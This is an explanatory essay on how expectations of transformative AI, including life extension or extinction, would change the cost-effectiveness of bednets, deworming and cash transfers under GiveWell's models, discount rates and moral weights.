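# Does near-term AGI make today's global health interventions more or less valuable?

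## What do bednets, cash transfers and deworming achieve, and when?

Insecticide-treated bednets, cash transfers and deworming tablets are well-known ways for donors in rich countries to help people in very poor ones. Nets keep malaria-carrying mosquitoes off sleeping children, cash lets families buy what they lack, and the tablets clear parasitic worms from schoolchildren. Charity researchers have spent years estimating how much good each does per dollar, mostly with models in which the future resembles the present but is somewhat richer.

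Some donors and researchers now expect AI to transform the world within years. If they are right, a bednet bought today could be worth more or less than cost-effectiveness models suggest, because much of its benefit comes decades later, in the adult life of a child who would otherwise have died. AI might make that adult life far richer and longer, or cut it short.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A person's AI timelines are their probabilities for when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, and "short" timelines put it within about ten years. AGI may exist for years before it changes lives in a Ugandan village, and for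 global health the date of that change matters more than the date AGI arrives.

AI could change a programme's value in three ways. It could make later gains less important. A child who avoids malaria may earn slightly more as an adult, but the extra income counts for little if everyone is many times richer by then. AI could also lengthen the lives the programme saves through better medicine, or cut them short through catastrophe. And it could make the programme unnecessary by ending malaria or poverty before the benefits arrive. These effects matter more for later benefits, so they could greatly change the value of a slightly higher wage in 2050 but would barely affect the value of extra food eaten next year.

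### How GiveWell compares programmes

Most of the published numbers come from GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and directs donors' money to the most cost-effective programmes it can find. To compare averting a death with raising someone's income, it gives each outcome a value, which it calls a moral weight. Doubling one person's consumption for one year has a weight of 1. GiveWell (2025) assigns 84 to averting a newborn's death, 134 to averting a five-year-old's and 86 to averting a forty-year-old's. Averting the loss of a year of healthy life to disability has a weight of 2.3.

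The weights began as the opinions of GiveWell's staff. In 2019 the research firm IDinsight surveyed about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. They cared more about averting deaths, relative to raising incomes, than the staff had, and they valued young children's lives much more highly than adults'. About 70 large donors later helped set how the weights vary by age. GiveWell says it remains unsatisfied with the result, which it describes as a patchwork of ad hoc projects.

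GiveWell assigns a single value of 134 units to averting a child's death, rather than adding up the years the child has left. The figure therefore doesn't show how much value would remain if AI meant the child lived only ten more years, or how much to add if the child lived two hundred. For a rough estimate, we can use GiveWell's value of 2.3 units per year of life, which it got by dividing its weights for deaths from age ten upwards by the years of life remaining at each age. At that rate, ten years of life are worth 23 units, about a sixth of the 134.

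GiveWell measures every outcome in one unit, so it can state a programme's value as a multiple of cash, meaning how much good the programme does per dollar compared with giving poor households money unconditionally.

### Nets

GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) uses Uganda to work through a hypothetical $1 million donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys nets for campaigns run by national malaria programmes. The figures date from December 2023.

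Delivering a net there costs $4.25. People use 63% of the nets, about 1.8 people sleep under each, and 17% of those people are under five. That works out at about $22 for each young child covered, or some 45,000 children for the whole grant. Each net gives two years of effective protection. Without nets, malaria and the illnesses it worsens kill 0.64% of young children a year, and GiveWell estimates that nets cut this by 51%. So the deaths averted are

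45,000 × 2 × 0.0064 × 0.51 ≈ 294,

or one for every $3,400. The 2023 model gives each of these deaths a weight of 116, and on that benefit alone nets come out about 10 times as good as cash.

Preventing young children's deaths accounts for only 59% of the modelled benefits, though. Deaths averted at older ages add 9%, and higher income in later life adds 32%, which brings the total to roughly 17 times cash. GiveWell then raises the figure by 38% for side benefits and drawbacks, and lowers it by 4% for risks specific to the charity and by a further 32% because other funders might have paid for nets anyway. The final estimate is 15.5 times cash and about $5,000 per death averted. These figures are imprecise, and varying the malaria death rate alone across GiveWell's middle range of 0.3% to 0.9% moves the result between 8 and 21 times cash.

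The 32% from later income has the weakest evidence and takes the longest to arrive. The estimate is based on two studies of old eradication campaigns, one covering the American South and three Latin American countries, the other India. Together they imply that each childhood case of malaria averted raises adult income by 2.15%. GiveWell cuts this by 70% for doubts about the evidence and by another 10% for differences between those campaigns and today's nets, which leaves 0.6%. The gain is tiny for one person but adds up, because the $1 million averts about 80,000 childhood cases.

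The average child who benefits is about seven when the nets arrive and starts work at about seventeen, so the extra income starts about a decade after the donation and continues for forty years. Even after GiveWell discounts this income by 4% a year, about 60% of its value comes twenty years or more after the nets arrive.

The reduction in deaths comes much sooner. The "two years" of protection is a total over a three-year campaign cycle, during which the protection fades. In its first year, one common brand of net gives 98% as much protection as the nets in the original trials. This falls to 77% in the second year and 52% in the third.

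Newer figures are similar. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, which describes a $96 million grant from December 2024, uses Nigeria as its worked example. Reaching a young child there costs about $20, but 22% of those children would have slept under a net anyway, and protection lasts only 1.2 years. However, malaria kills slightly more children there than in the Ugandan example. GiveWell estimates that the nets cost about $4,300 per life saved and are 15 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. Half the modelled benefit comes from preventing young children's deaths, 20% from preventing deaths at older ages and 30% from raising later income.

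The delay before nets go up also matters to a donor with short timelines. GiveWell recommended this grant in December 2024 for campaigns due to start between June 2025 (in Zambia) and December 2026 (in two Nigerian states). Nets from the last campaigns would still give some protection in 2029. The deaths averted would fall within the next few years, but most of the life saved would come later. A two-year-old who survives because of one of those last nets would turn eighteen in about 2042.

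### Deworming

Deworming is the slowest of the three to produce its expected benefits. GiveWell funds Deworm the World, which supports government-run programmes, because it believes that treatment at an important stage of childhood leads to long-term gains in income and quality of life. The Happier Lives Institute, which assesses charities by their effect on wellbeing, points out that GiveWell's estimate of those gains depends on a single dataset, the Kenya Life Panel Survey, which follows children from a school deworming trial into adulthood.

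Income and consumption were about 11% higher in the treated group, based on pooled data from surveys about ten, fifteen and twenty years after treatment. GiveWell considers this implausibly large and counts only 13% of it, a gain of about 1.4%. The gain starts about eight years after treatment, when the children begin work. GiveWell assumes the gain lasts for a forty-year career, as it does for nets, but subtracts 10% for deworming because the effect may fade.

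Deworming may also save lives a generation later. *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming* (Walker, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used 23 years of data on more than 6,500 of the original participants and their children. Among the children of treated participants, deaths before age five were 22% lower, or 17 fewer per 1,000 live births.

A programme can also become unnecessary for reasons unrelated to AI. Worms have become much rarer in Kenya, and GiveWell plans to support deworming there only until 2027, while Deworm the World prepares to leave.

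### Cash

GiveDirectly, a nonprofit, sends a one-off transfer of about $1,000 by mobile phone to households in poor parts of Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) assumes that the gains last ten years but shrink fast. In Kenya, where recipients start from about $650 of consumption per person a year, the transfer adds $278 per person in the first year (43%), $84 in the second, $43 in the fifth and $14 in the tenth. GiveWell's yearly values imply that recipients get 45% of their total benefit in the first year and 85% within five. Neighbours who receive no transfer also gain, because recipients spend money in local shops, and GiveWell attributes about a third of the programme's total value to these neighbours' gains.

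GiveWell may assume that the benefits of cash transfers fade too quickly. Researchers have sent it unpublished results from one Kenyan trial in which recipients' spending was still 12% higher after five to seven years, almost the same gap as at the earlier follow-up. GiveWell puts little weight on this for now because other long-run studies of cash suggest otherwise. If the result holds, cash does more good than GiveWell assumes, but over a longer period, so more of its value would come after any AI transition.

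In the same review, GiveWell (2024) estimated that GiveDirectly's programme was 3 to 4 times more cost-effective than it had previously thought. The programmes GiveWell funds were still at least twice as cost-effective as cash under the new estimate. The multiple of 15.5 for Ugandan nets uses the old, lower value of cash, and would be about 4 or 5 with the new one. GiveWell has since replaced the old cash benchmark with a new approach, so multiples from different years may not be directly comparable.

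Part of the upward revision came from evidence that cash transfers reduce infant deaths. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, studied 653 villages in western Kenya, where GiveDirectly had paid $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in three instalments over eight months. The villages that received the money were chosen at random. Whether one third or two thirds of the villages in each local cluster received it was also random, which let the researchers measure effects on neighbouring villages. In 2023 they collected birth histories from households across the area, covering more than 100,000 births.

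Where the most cash had arrived, infant deaths in recipient households fell by 48%, or 19.5 per 1,000 births, during the payment period, and deaths before age five fell by 45%. A simpler analysis, which uses less information about where the money went, gives declines of 44% and 31%, so the infant estimate depends less on the choice of analysis.

The effect on infant deaths depended almost entirely on when families received the money. Among babies whose families were receiving it in the month of birth, almost 40 fewer per 1,000 died. Cash that stopped before the last three months of pregnancy had essentially no effect, and once the programme ended, infant death rates in the treated villages returned to the level of the other villages. Walker and colleagues found that women in recipient households worked about 24 fewer hours a week in the months around a birth, and hospital deliveries rose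 by 45%.

The drop in deaths was largest among babies born in the first nine months after payments began, whose mothers were already pregnant when they learned about the cash. A change in who had children is therefore unlikely to explain it. Births rose by about 10% for a while, but mainly after more than two years.

GiveWell halves the result in its own model, where deaths averted make up 8% to 14% of the value of cash, depending on the country. Even if the full result holds, cash is an expensive way to save a life, because most households that receive it aren't expecting a baby. Walker and colleagues put the cost at about $299,000 per child death averted, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Paying only women in the last three months of pregnancy would lower it to about $92,000, or $39,000 without the price adjustment. The $39,000 figure is still nearly eight times GiveWell's figure for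 nets in Uganda.

The table sets out the timing, counting from the day the net, tablet or money arrives.

| Programme | Main benefit | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nets | Deaths averted, mostly of young children | Within about three years; the years of life follow over decades |
| Nets | Higher adult income, about a third of the modelled value | From about year 10, for about 40 years |
| Deworming | Higher adult income | From about year 8, for about 40 years |
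| Cash | Higher consumption | Nearly half in the first year, most of the rest within five |
| Cash | Infant deaths averted | Around the time of birth, while payments are under way |

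## Should benefits expected after transformative AI be discounted?

A donor who expects AI to transform the world in the 2030s has a reason to care less about the wages a child will earn in the 2040s. GiveWell already discounts those wages at 4% a year, and part of that 4% allows for upheavals. Its critics argue that this part is too small.

### What the 4% covers

A discount rate sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At 4%, a gain twenty years away has 46% of the weight of the same gain today. GiveWell (2020) arrived at this rate in an internal note by adding three parts, and still used it in 2022, when outside critics examined it.

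The largest part, 1.7%, is for improving circumstances. GiveWell expects consumption to grow by 3% a year, and extra money matters less to people who have more of it. The discount is smaller than the growth rate because GiveWell measures benefits as percentage gains in income, and 1% of a larger income is more money. Jenny Kudymowa and James Hu, in *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (2023), express this part as (η − 1) × g, where g is growth and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. GiveWell's η of 1.59 gives 0.59 × 3%, or about 1.8%, and they attribute the difference from 1.7% to a small calculation error. They also note that GiveWell's models elsewhere imply an η of 1, which would reduce this part to zero and the whole rate to 2.3%.

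Another 0.9% is for "compounding non-monetary benefits", such as lower stress and better nutrition, which make money more useful the earlier it arrives. This number was a compromise. James Snowden, the GiveWell researcher who led the work, told Kudymowa and Hu that he wanted to cut it from 1.9% to zero and that his colleague Caitlin McGugan argued for keeping some of it.

The remaining 1.4% is for temporal uncertainty, the yearly chance that an upheaval prevents the expected benefits. GiveWell's examples are major changes in economic structure, catastrophe and political instability. Snowden chose the number by judgement. McGugan preferred an overall rate of 6%, though she considered 4% reasonable.

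The full 4% applies mainly to later income. For health, GiveWell's statements differ. The 2020 note excludes averted deaths from discounting altogether, while Kudymowa and Hu report that GiveWell discounts health benefits by the 1.4% alone. GiveWell's more recent *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) fits the second account. It uses the example of a programme that prevents a disability for thirty years, and notes that a real estimate would discount those years for uncertainty. A 1.4% rate would reduce the total benefit by nearly a fifth. For nets the difference hardly matters, because they avert deaths within about three years, and discounting at 1.4% a year over that period takes off only 4%.

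### The argument for a higher rate

In 2022 GiveWell held a contest for criticism of its work. One entrant, Oscar Delaney, argued that transformative AI is exactly the kind of upheaval the 1.4% should cover, and that many AI researchers consider it far more likely than that. He didn't offer a forecast of his own. He used one from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had just put a 50% chance on transformative AI by 2040, then eighteen years away. If the chance x is the same every year, then

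(1 − x)^18 = 0.5, so x ≈ 3.8%.

A survey of 738 experts that August had a later median, 2059, which works out at 1.9% a year.

Delaney assumed that most of GiveWell's 1.4% was for other dangers, such as wars and pandemics, so he added most of his allowance for AI on top of it, raising the total discount rate to 7%. That cuts the value of deworming by 45% to 46%. When he used the survey's date instead, he got a total rate of about 5%, which cuts the value by 19%. He added that GiveWell might expect AI to take longer, but that it should then explain why.

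The table applies his arithmetic to shorter timelines. The third column shows how much weight a benefit due in year 15 keeps when discounted only for the chance of transformative AI. The last column shows how much of the value of deworming's later income gains remains when that chance is added to GiveWell's existing 4% discount rate, assuming the gains start after eight years and last for forty. Both calculations give no value to benefits that come after transformative AI arrives.

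| Median arrival | Yearly chance | Weight kept by a benefit due in year 15 | Deworming's later income kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 13% | 10% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 35% | 27% |
| 18 years | 3.8% | 56% | 46% |
| 37 years | 1.9% | 76% | 67% |

Both of Delaney's forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what forecasters think in late 2026. Cotra's forecast of 2040 is now about fourteen years away, which falls between the second and third rows of the table. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once put a 50% chance on AGI within about four years, a shorter timeline than any in the table.

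A donor who is unsure which row to believe should work out each case separately and average the results, rather than average the yearly chances. Suppose she gives equal odds to a median of 5 years and a median of 37. She would then count 38% of deworming's later income, compared with 24% if she averaged the yearly chances, because most of the late benefits come in the cases where transformative AI arrives late. Delaney made the same mathematical point about GiveWell's discount rate in a separate contest entry. Someone who thinks discount rates of 2% and 6% are equally likely should value deworming about 12% more highly than someone who is certain of 4%. Uncertainty about timelines therefore weakens his argument for a higher rate but doesn't eliminate it.

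### Do the reviews of the rate settle it?

Other researchers have checked GiveWell's 4% and mostly ended up close to it. They spent little time on AI, however.

Sanjay Joshi of SoGive, a group that analyses charities, entered the same contest and tentatively recommended 4.8%. He replaced the 1.4% with 2.3%: 1% for pandemics, 0.5% for nuclear war, 0.5% for other conflict, 0.1% for AI and 0.2% for everything else. He then subtracted 0.1 percentage points from the total because the right rate is uncertain. His AI figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. It therefore excludes futures in which people survive but the economy is transformed, which also matter to a forecast of wages. With Delaney's 3.8% in place of the 0.1%, Joshi's total would be 8.5%.

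GiveWell commissioned the review by Kudymowa and Hu, who worked at the research group Rethink Priorities. They recommended raising the rate to 4.3% because of a higher growth forecast and the corrected formula. They tentatively kept the 1.4% for upheavals because it seemed roughly in line with other organisations' figures of 0.1% to 2.3%, but they had spent little time on it and had low confidence in it. Many of those figures cover only extinction or catastrophe, while GiveWell's definition also includes economic change. Open Philanthropy, a funder, told them that it generally used 0.225% a year for extinction risk over periods longer than 25 years. Agreement with such figures is therefore weak evidence that 1.4% is enough for AI. The review also left out Delaney's point about averaging, which Rethink Priorities and GiveWell had agreed was beyond its scope.

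In January 2026 the Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published its assessments of the Rethink Priorities review. *Evaluation 1 (brief)* (2026) supports a 4.3% discount rate but notes "enormous uncertainty" about the inputs. *Evaluation 2* (2026) accepts either 4.0% or 4.3% and treats the difference as unimportant, because the right rates for different regions probably differ by at least as much. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that GiveWell's 4% applies to percentage gains in consumption. With incomes growing at 3% a year, that equals a discount of over 7% on gains measured in money, which matters when comparing GiveWell with organisations that discount money directly. The summary's main findings concern how to value money and health over time and don't include temporal uncertainty.

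### Arrival and effect

In Delaney's calculation, the benefits stop when transformative AI arrives. A reader replied that the poorest countries might not change much until years later. Delaney agreed that this weakened his conclusion and said he had been picturing a world that quickly collapses or starts growing by 20% or more a year.

The discount depends heavily on the delay between transformative AI's arrival and its effects on the families GiveWell's charities serve. Suppose the median arrival time is five years from now and the effects take another ten years to reach these families. A benefit due in year 15 then keeps 50% of its weight, compared with 13% if there were no delay. The later income gains from deworming keep 37% of their weight instead of 10%.

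Later income might also keep some of its value after transformative AI. If AI makes everyone ten times richer but people still live on wages, a worker who is 1% more productive still earns 1% more. With GiveWell's η of 1.59, that gain is worth about a quarter of what it would have been without AI, while with an η of 1 it keeps its full value. But if AI does most of the work and people live on something other than wages, being more productive may add nothing to their income. In a catastrophe, the gain would be lost.

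These points make the discounts in the table upper limits for each timeline. Even so, GiveWell's allowance of 1.4% a year looks too low for anyone who expects AI to reshape poor economies within twenty years. A 50% chance of that happening within twenty years is equivalent to 3.4% a year, before counting any other kind of upheaval. For someone who expects the change to take fifty years to reach poor economies, the equivalent is 1.4% a year, which leaves no room in GiveWell's allowance for other upheaval.

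### Should donors favour faster benefits?

Tristan Cook, who had been working on how to schedule spending on AI safety, built a model in 2022 for funders of global health and animal welfare. He divided programmes into fast interventions, whose benefits come at once and then stop, and slow ones, which go on producing benefits for years. Pain relief is fast and schooling is slow. The funder chooses how much to spend on each kind every year, and any money left over earns interest. Spending on slow programmes builds up a stock of continuing benefits, which gradually wears away. The best plan is the one with the largest total of

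(fast benefits this year + benefits from the slow stock) × chance that AGI has not yet arrived,

added up over all years, with a further discount for other risks. Cook also included a chance that the funder gets a year's warning of AGI and spends everything left on fast programmes.

In his first example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. The best fast programme does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much over the long run. Money grows at 5% a year, the discount for other risks is 3%, and the chance of a year's warning is 50%. The funder funds both kinds of programme, partly because the best slow opportunities run out. The second example changes only the timelines, to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, and the funder spends more on fast programmes.

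On Cook's numbers, a slow programme eventually does twenty times its first-year good if AGI never comes, while a fast one does five times that first-year amount. If the slow programme's benefits fade at a steady 5% a year, a rough calculation suggests that the fast programme does more good once the yearly chance of AGI exceeds about 12%, which means a median wait of just under six years. The calculation ignores diminishing returns, which justify funding some fast programmes even when the median is well above six years. The fivefold advantage is also Cook's assumption rather than a measurement, and he offered the model as an illustration because its results are sensitive to the inputs.

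He weakly endorsed advising these funders to include AGI timelines in their estimates, spend somewhat sooner, and consider funding fast programmes, perhaps setting up the means to expand them if a warning comes.

One commenter said the idea "almost seems like parody", arguing that a funder convinced that AGI was imminent would surely try to influence or prepare for the transition rather than fund quick improvements in welfare. Cook replied that global health and animal welfare are worthwhile in their own right, and that a lot of money is already set aside for them. He expected his suggestion to become more palatable as AGI got closer. The objection is about which cause to fund, so it does not help a donor who has already chosen global health decide between programmes.

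Kokotajlo suggests a simpler rule, which is to ignore effects such as higher income in twenty years and ask how much good a programme does in the next five, or else to discount by 10% a year. These two versions can give quite different answers, since a five-year limit removes all of deworming's later income gains while a 10% rate leaves about a third of them. Some development organisations, including the World Bank (10% to 12%) and the research network J-PAL (10%), already use rates that high for reasons unrelated to AI.

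Kokotajlo asked GiveWell how steeper discounting would affect its recommendations. GiveWell replied that a 10% rate would lower its estimates of later income for all four of its top charities, but it didn't expect the list to change. Deworming would look worse, and so might some of the projects GiveWell funds.

Joshi's figures support that answer. When he used a 10% discount rate in GiveWell's 2022 model, the Against Malaria Foundation's cost-effectiveness fell by 14%, while that of four deworming charities fell by 64% to 68%. One of them, the SCI Foundation, dropped from 13.5 times as cost-effective as cash to 4.3 times. Two top charities, which provide vitamin A supplements and encourage childhood vaccination, improved relative to cash because the cost-effectiveness of cash fell by 11%.

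A harsher test is to remove later income altogether. Later income makes up 32% of the modelled benefits of nets in Uganda, so their value would fall from 15.5 times cash to about 10.5 times, if the value of cash stays fixed. That is still above GiveWell's funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant, which was 8 times cash in December 2024. But GiveWell rated the places covered by its grant that month at 9 to 19 times cash, with 18% to 39% of the benefits coming from later income. A place at 9 times cash would fall below the bar even if it lost only 18% of its value. The bar might also come down, because other programmes would lose value too.

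GiveWell has since made its estimates of later income more consistent across programmes. Its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that later income makes up 20% to 30% of benefits across the top charities, compared with 10% to 40% before. A donor who gives later income no weight would therefore still count at least 70% of these programmes' modelled value, as long as she counts each averted death in full.

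Kokotajlo's five-year limit, taken literally, would reduce that value too. Five more years of life, at GiveWell's value per year, are worth less than a tenth of the value it assigns to averting a five-year-old's death. Yet Kokotajlo recommends bednets as a programme that benefits people quickly, which makes sense only if a child saved now has a good chance of living well beyond those five years.

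## Is saving a life worth more if the person lives to see advanced AI?

Oscar Delaney's case for a higher discount rate was about deworming, where the main benefit is future wages. A reader replied that AI might also lengthen the lives GiveWell's charities save. Delaney agreed, and suggested that the best guess for the life expectancy of someone alive today might be over 100 years. In a later comment, he said he assumed that, to donors who expect transformative AI, saving lives now would seem much more valuable and programmes like deworming much less.

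On this basis, Cleo Nardo argues in a short online post that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence to be extremely far off should choose charities that save lives, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, over charities that raise welfare, such as GiveDirectly. A child who escapes malaria may live a far longer and better life than today's models assume, whereas a family that receives cash will probably reach the same future anyway, and a better year or two beforehand will be a small part of their lives.

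Life-saving and welfare-raising charities overlap. Bednets get about a third of their modelled value from later income, and cash transfers save some infants' lives. Nardo also lists Helen Keller International among the welfare-raising charities, although GiveWell funds its vitamin A supplements mainly because they prevent child deaths. The rule therefore works better when applied to benefits rather than to charities, with averted deaths counting for more and income gains for less.

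### Nardo's model

Nardo compares two ways to spend $5,000: saving a five-year-old in Zambia, or giving $1,000 to each of five Kenyan families, which include about ten adults in total. The model adds up each person's welfare over a whole life and takes the natural logarithm, so doubling someone's lifetime welfare is worth the same however much they started with. It assumes that an ordinary life lasts 80 years at 1 unit of welfare a year. It also assumes that superintelligence arrives in 50 years with probability p, and that people then live to age 1,000 at 1,000 units a year.

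Without superintelligence, saving the child raises their lifetime welfare from 5 to 80, a gain of log 80 − log 5 = 2.77. With superintelligence, the saved child lives 50 ordinary years and 950 extraordinary ones, which brings their lifetime welfare to 950,050 and the gain to log 950,050 − log 5 = 12.15.

Without superintelligence, cash doubles each adult's welfare from 80 to 160, a gain of 0.69 natural-log units each, or 6.93 for all ten. With superintelligence, cash adds 50 to each adult's 950,050, and the ten gains total 0.00053 log units.

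| Chance of superintelligence (p) | Value of saving the child | Value of the cash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 6.93 | Cash 2.5 times better |
| 0.5 | 7.46 | 3.47 | Nets about twice as good |
| 1 | 12.15 | 0.00053 | Nets about 23,000 times better |

The two options are equal when

2.77(1 − p) + 12.15p = 6.93(1 − p) + 0.00053p,

which gives p ≈ 0.255. On these numbers, a donor who sees more than about one chance in four of superintelligence should prefer nets.

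Nardo says the numbers are completely made up, and suspects that those for life after superintelligence are too low. The assumption about cash matters more. Going from 80 to 160 means a single transfer doubles a person's welfare for life, whereas GiveWell assumes the gains shrink fast and end after ten years. If the transfer instead doubles welfare for one year, each adult goes from 80 to 81, the ten gains add up to 0.12, and nets beat cash by about 22 to 1 even at p = 0. So the switch from cash to nets as p rises comes from treating the cash as a lifelong benefit. Superintelligence still widens the gap, to about 120 to 1 at p = 0.5.

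Superintelligence makes the child's lifetime welfare almost 12,000 times larger but, because of the logarithm, the value of the rescue only 4.4 times larger. The logarithm also shrinks the value of the cash to almost nothing. If a donor adds up welfare without taking the logarithm, the recipients' extra units before superintelligence are worth just as much however rich they become later. Nets then overtake cash once p passes about 0.0008, entirely because the child's gain is so large. A donor can therefore reject Nardo's claim about cash and still accept the one about the child.

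The logarithmic model fails for very young children. The value it assigns to saving a child's life grows without limit as the child's age approaches zero, whereas GiveWell gives less weight to averting a newborn's death than a five-year-old's. This matters for nets because most of the deaths they prevent are of children under five.

### If AI causes a catastrophe

Nardo's model leaves out the possibility that AI kills everyone. If that happens in ten years, a child saved today gains ten years of life instead of about sixty.

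GiveWell's figures for Uganda allow a rough calculation. Ten years of life are worth 23 units, while the 2023 model from GiveWell gives a weight of 116 to averting a death under five and 73 to averting a later one. These deaths supply 59% and 9% of the modelled benefits. Later income drops out, because the average child would only just be starting work. With the value of cash held fixed, nets are worth

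15.5 × (0.59 × 23/116 + 0.09 × 23/73) ≈ 2.3 times cash.

If the catastrophe comes in five years, they are worth about 1.1 times cash.

Both results use GiveWell's old value for cash. With the new value, nets would be about 0.6 to 0.8 times as good as cash in the ten-year case. Cash would lose little of its value in that case, since most of its benefit comes within five years. A donor certain of extinction within ten years should probably choose cash, which is the opposite of Nardo's advice.

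The table compares the three futures for Uganda, using the old value of cash.

| Future | What a saved child gains | What a cash recipient gains | Nets as a multiple of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | About sixty years of ordinary life, with slightly higher wages | Several years of higher consumption | 15.5 |
| Good outcome | A life that may be much longer and richer; higher wages may not matter | The same few years, as a tiny share of a rich lifetime | At least 10.5, before counting any extra years |
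| Catastrophe in ten years | About ten years | Most of the usual benefit | About 2 |

To combine these futures, a donor needs to know how many times more a saved life is worth in the good outcome than in an ordinary future. Call this number M. In the ten-year catastrophe a young child's life keeps about a fifth of its usual value and so loses about 0.8 of it. AI then makes saving that child more valuable overall if

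(chance of a good outcome) × (M − 1) > (chance of catastrophe) × 0.8.

M has to be more than 1.8 if the two are equally likely, and more than 7.4 if catastrophe is eight times as likely.

The second case is close to one Nardo discussed. A commenter who expected superintelligence to kill everyone in most futures and extend life enormously in a few noted that it would lower the median lifespan but might still raise the average. Nardo replied that the argument would still be persuasive with an 80% chance of extinction, 10% of extreme longevity and 10% of business as usual. If M is 4.4, as in the logarithmic model, a saved life at those odds is worth about 70% of its usual value, so AI makes nets less valuable than they seem today. They still beat cash, by about 8 to 1 on the old value and between 2 and 3 to 1 on the new one.

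Nardo also considered a world with one year left, followed by a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of extreme longevity. Removing a 10% risk of dying from malaria that year still seemed better to Nardo than doubling one's consumption for the year. The risk is 10% because nets help about a tenth as many people as cash. Under GiveWell's weights, however, doubling consumption is better, since it is worth 1 and a 10% chance of one more year is worth only 0.23. The small chance of a very long life adds about 0.5 if M is 4.4, and M would have to be nearly 7 for the two options to be equal.

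### How much are extra centuries worth?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, he estimates that life expectancy would be roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007). Counting years alone, superintelligence would therefore raise the life expectancy of people now living unless its chance of killing everyone exceeded 97%. Dividing 1,400 by 40 gives an M of about 35.

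Few people value their own lives this way. Bostrom points out that hardly anyone would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, so he also runs versions of his model in which each extra year adds less than the one before, and in which people discount later years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, and with a constant yearly risk of death, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for about 33 years and one of 40 years for about 18. This discounting lowers M from 35 to 1.8, which is just enough to break even when a good outcome and a catastrophe are equally likely. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, M would be 3.6.

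People disagree about whether donors should discount in this way. One forum commenter argued that most people discount their own future welfare substantially, so a donor who gives full weight to a thousand-year life may be overriding the preferences of the person they want to help. He suggested that donors could instead let most of the benefit come from the unusual minority who hardly discount at all. A five-year-old has no settled view on discounting, so the donor has to choose.

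Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that it is bad to die before about seventy but living far beyond that adds little. If they are right, a saved child would gain from a good AI outcome mainly through better years, and M could be close to 1. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks its supporters confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it, which superintelligence might remove. He adds that even now, many old people value extra time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

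The answer also depends on why death is bad. In *The elephant in the bednet*, written for the Happier Lives Institute, Plant, McGuire and Dupret compare three accounts. Under deprivationism, the loss is the number of years a person misses multiplied by how good those years would have been, so the extra centuries count in full and better years count for more. For example, if life becomes worth living at 2 on a ten-point scale, someone at 4 gains two points from each extra year. If superintelligence raised them to 9, they would gain seven, so M would be 3.5 before counting any increase in lifespan.

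On the time-relative interest account, death is a smaller loss when the person has only a weak psychological connection to their future self. Plant and colleagues consider a five-year-old with 65 years ahead of her. Saving her is worth 65 good years if people become fully connected to their future selves at five, 21 if this happens at fifteen and 12 if it happens at twenty-five. Their formula reduces the value of a longer life by the same proportion, so M stays the same. But the reasoning behind the formula seems to justify a further reduction, because a child has much less in common with the person she would be at nine hundred than with the person she would be at thirty.

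Epicureans hold that death isn't bad for the person who dies. On that view, a saved child's long future adds nothing to the value of nets, which would depend on their effects on income, illness and bereaved families. Philosophical differences like this change how charities rank even without AI. Plant and colleagues found that, depending only on the philosophical assumptions, the Against Malaria Foundation could be anywhere from one-twelfth to 1.3 times as cost-effective as StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depression. They have since updated their estimates for StrongMinds.

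### Would someone else enjoy the future instead?

Nardo's argument relies on a person-affecting view, the view that what matters is how well things go for particular people. On an impersonal view, total welfare matters, whoever has it. If people in a rich future can create as many happy people as they want, the child's survival might add little to that total.

The forum post *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* accepts that saving lives may be more valuable if people can later upload their minds to computers, but finds the case weaker if people can also be duplicated easily. One of Nardo's commenters argued that superintelligence might learn to turn physical resources into happiness regardless of how many people were alive at the start. Another suggested that the resources available for human welfare might be fixed, in which case one more survivor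 would slightly shorten everyone else's life.

If these critics are right, only the child's years before superintelligence count toward the total, so the calculation is the same as for a catastrophe. Nets in Uganda would be worth about 2 times the old value of cash if superintelligence were ten years away, and about 7 times if it were thirty.

Nardo replied that an impersonal view would make it morally neutral to kill 1,000 infants and replace them with equally happy ones, which violates common sense. But someone can object to killing without thinking that a saved life is worth more than a new one. Nardo also argues, more simply, that we should save children who are alive now even if we could replace them later. Nardo admits to a bias towards existing people and recommends acting under uncertainty between the two views. A donor who gives the views equal weight, and takes M as 4.4 on one and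 0.2 on the other, gets an average of 2.3, which is still above the 1.8 needed when a good outcome and a catastrophe are equally likely.

Readers also criticized Bostrom's use of the person-affecting view when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum. He told one critic that he wouldn't endorse the view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible ethics. Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every previous generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, which would probably have led to extinction long ago. This objection has less force for a donor choosing between nets and cash, because buying a net doesn't put future generations at risk.

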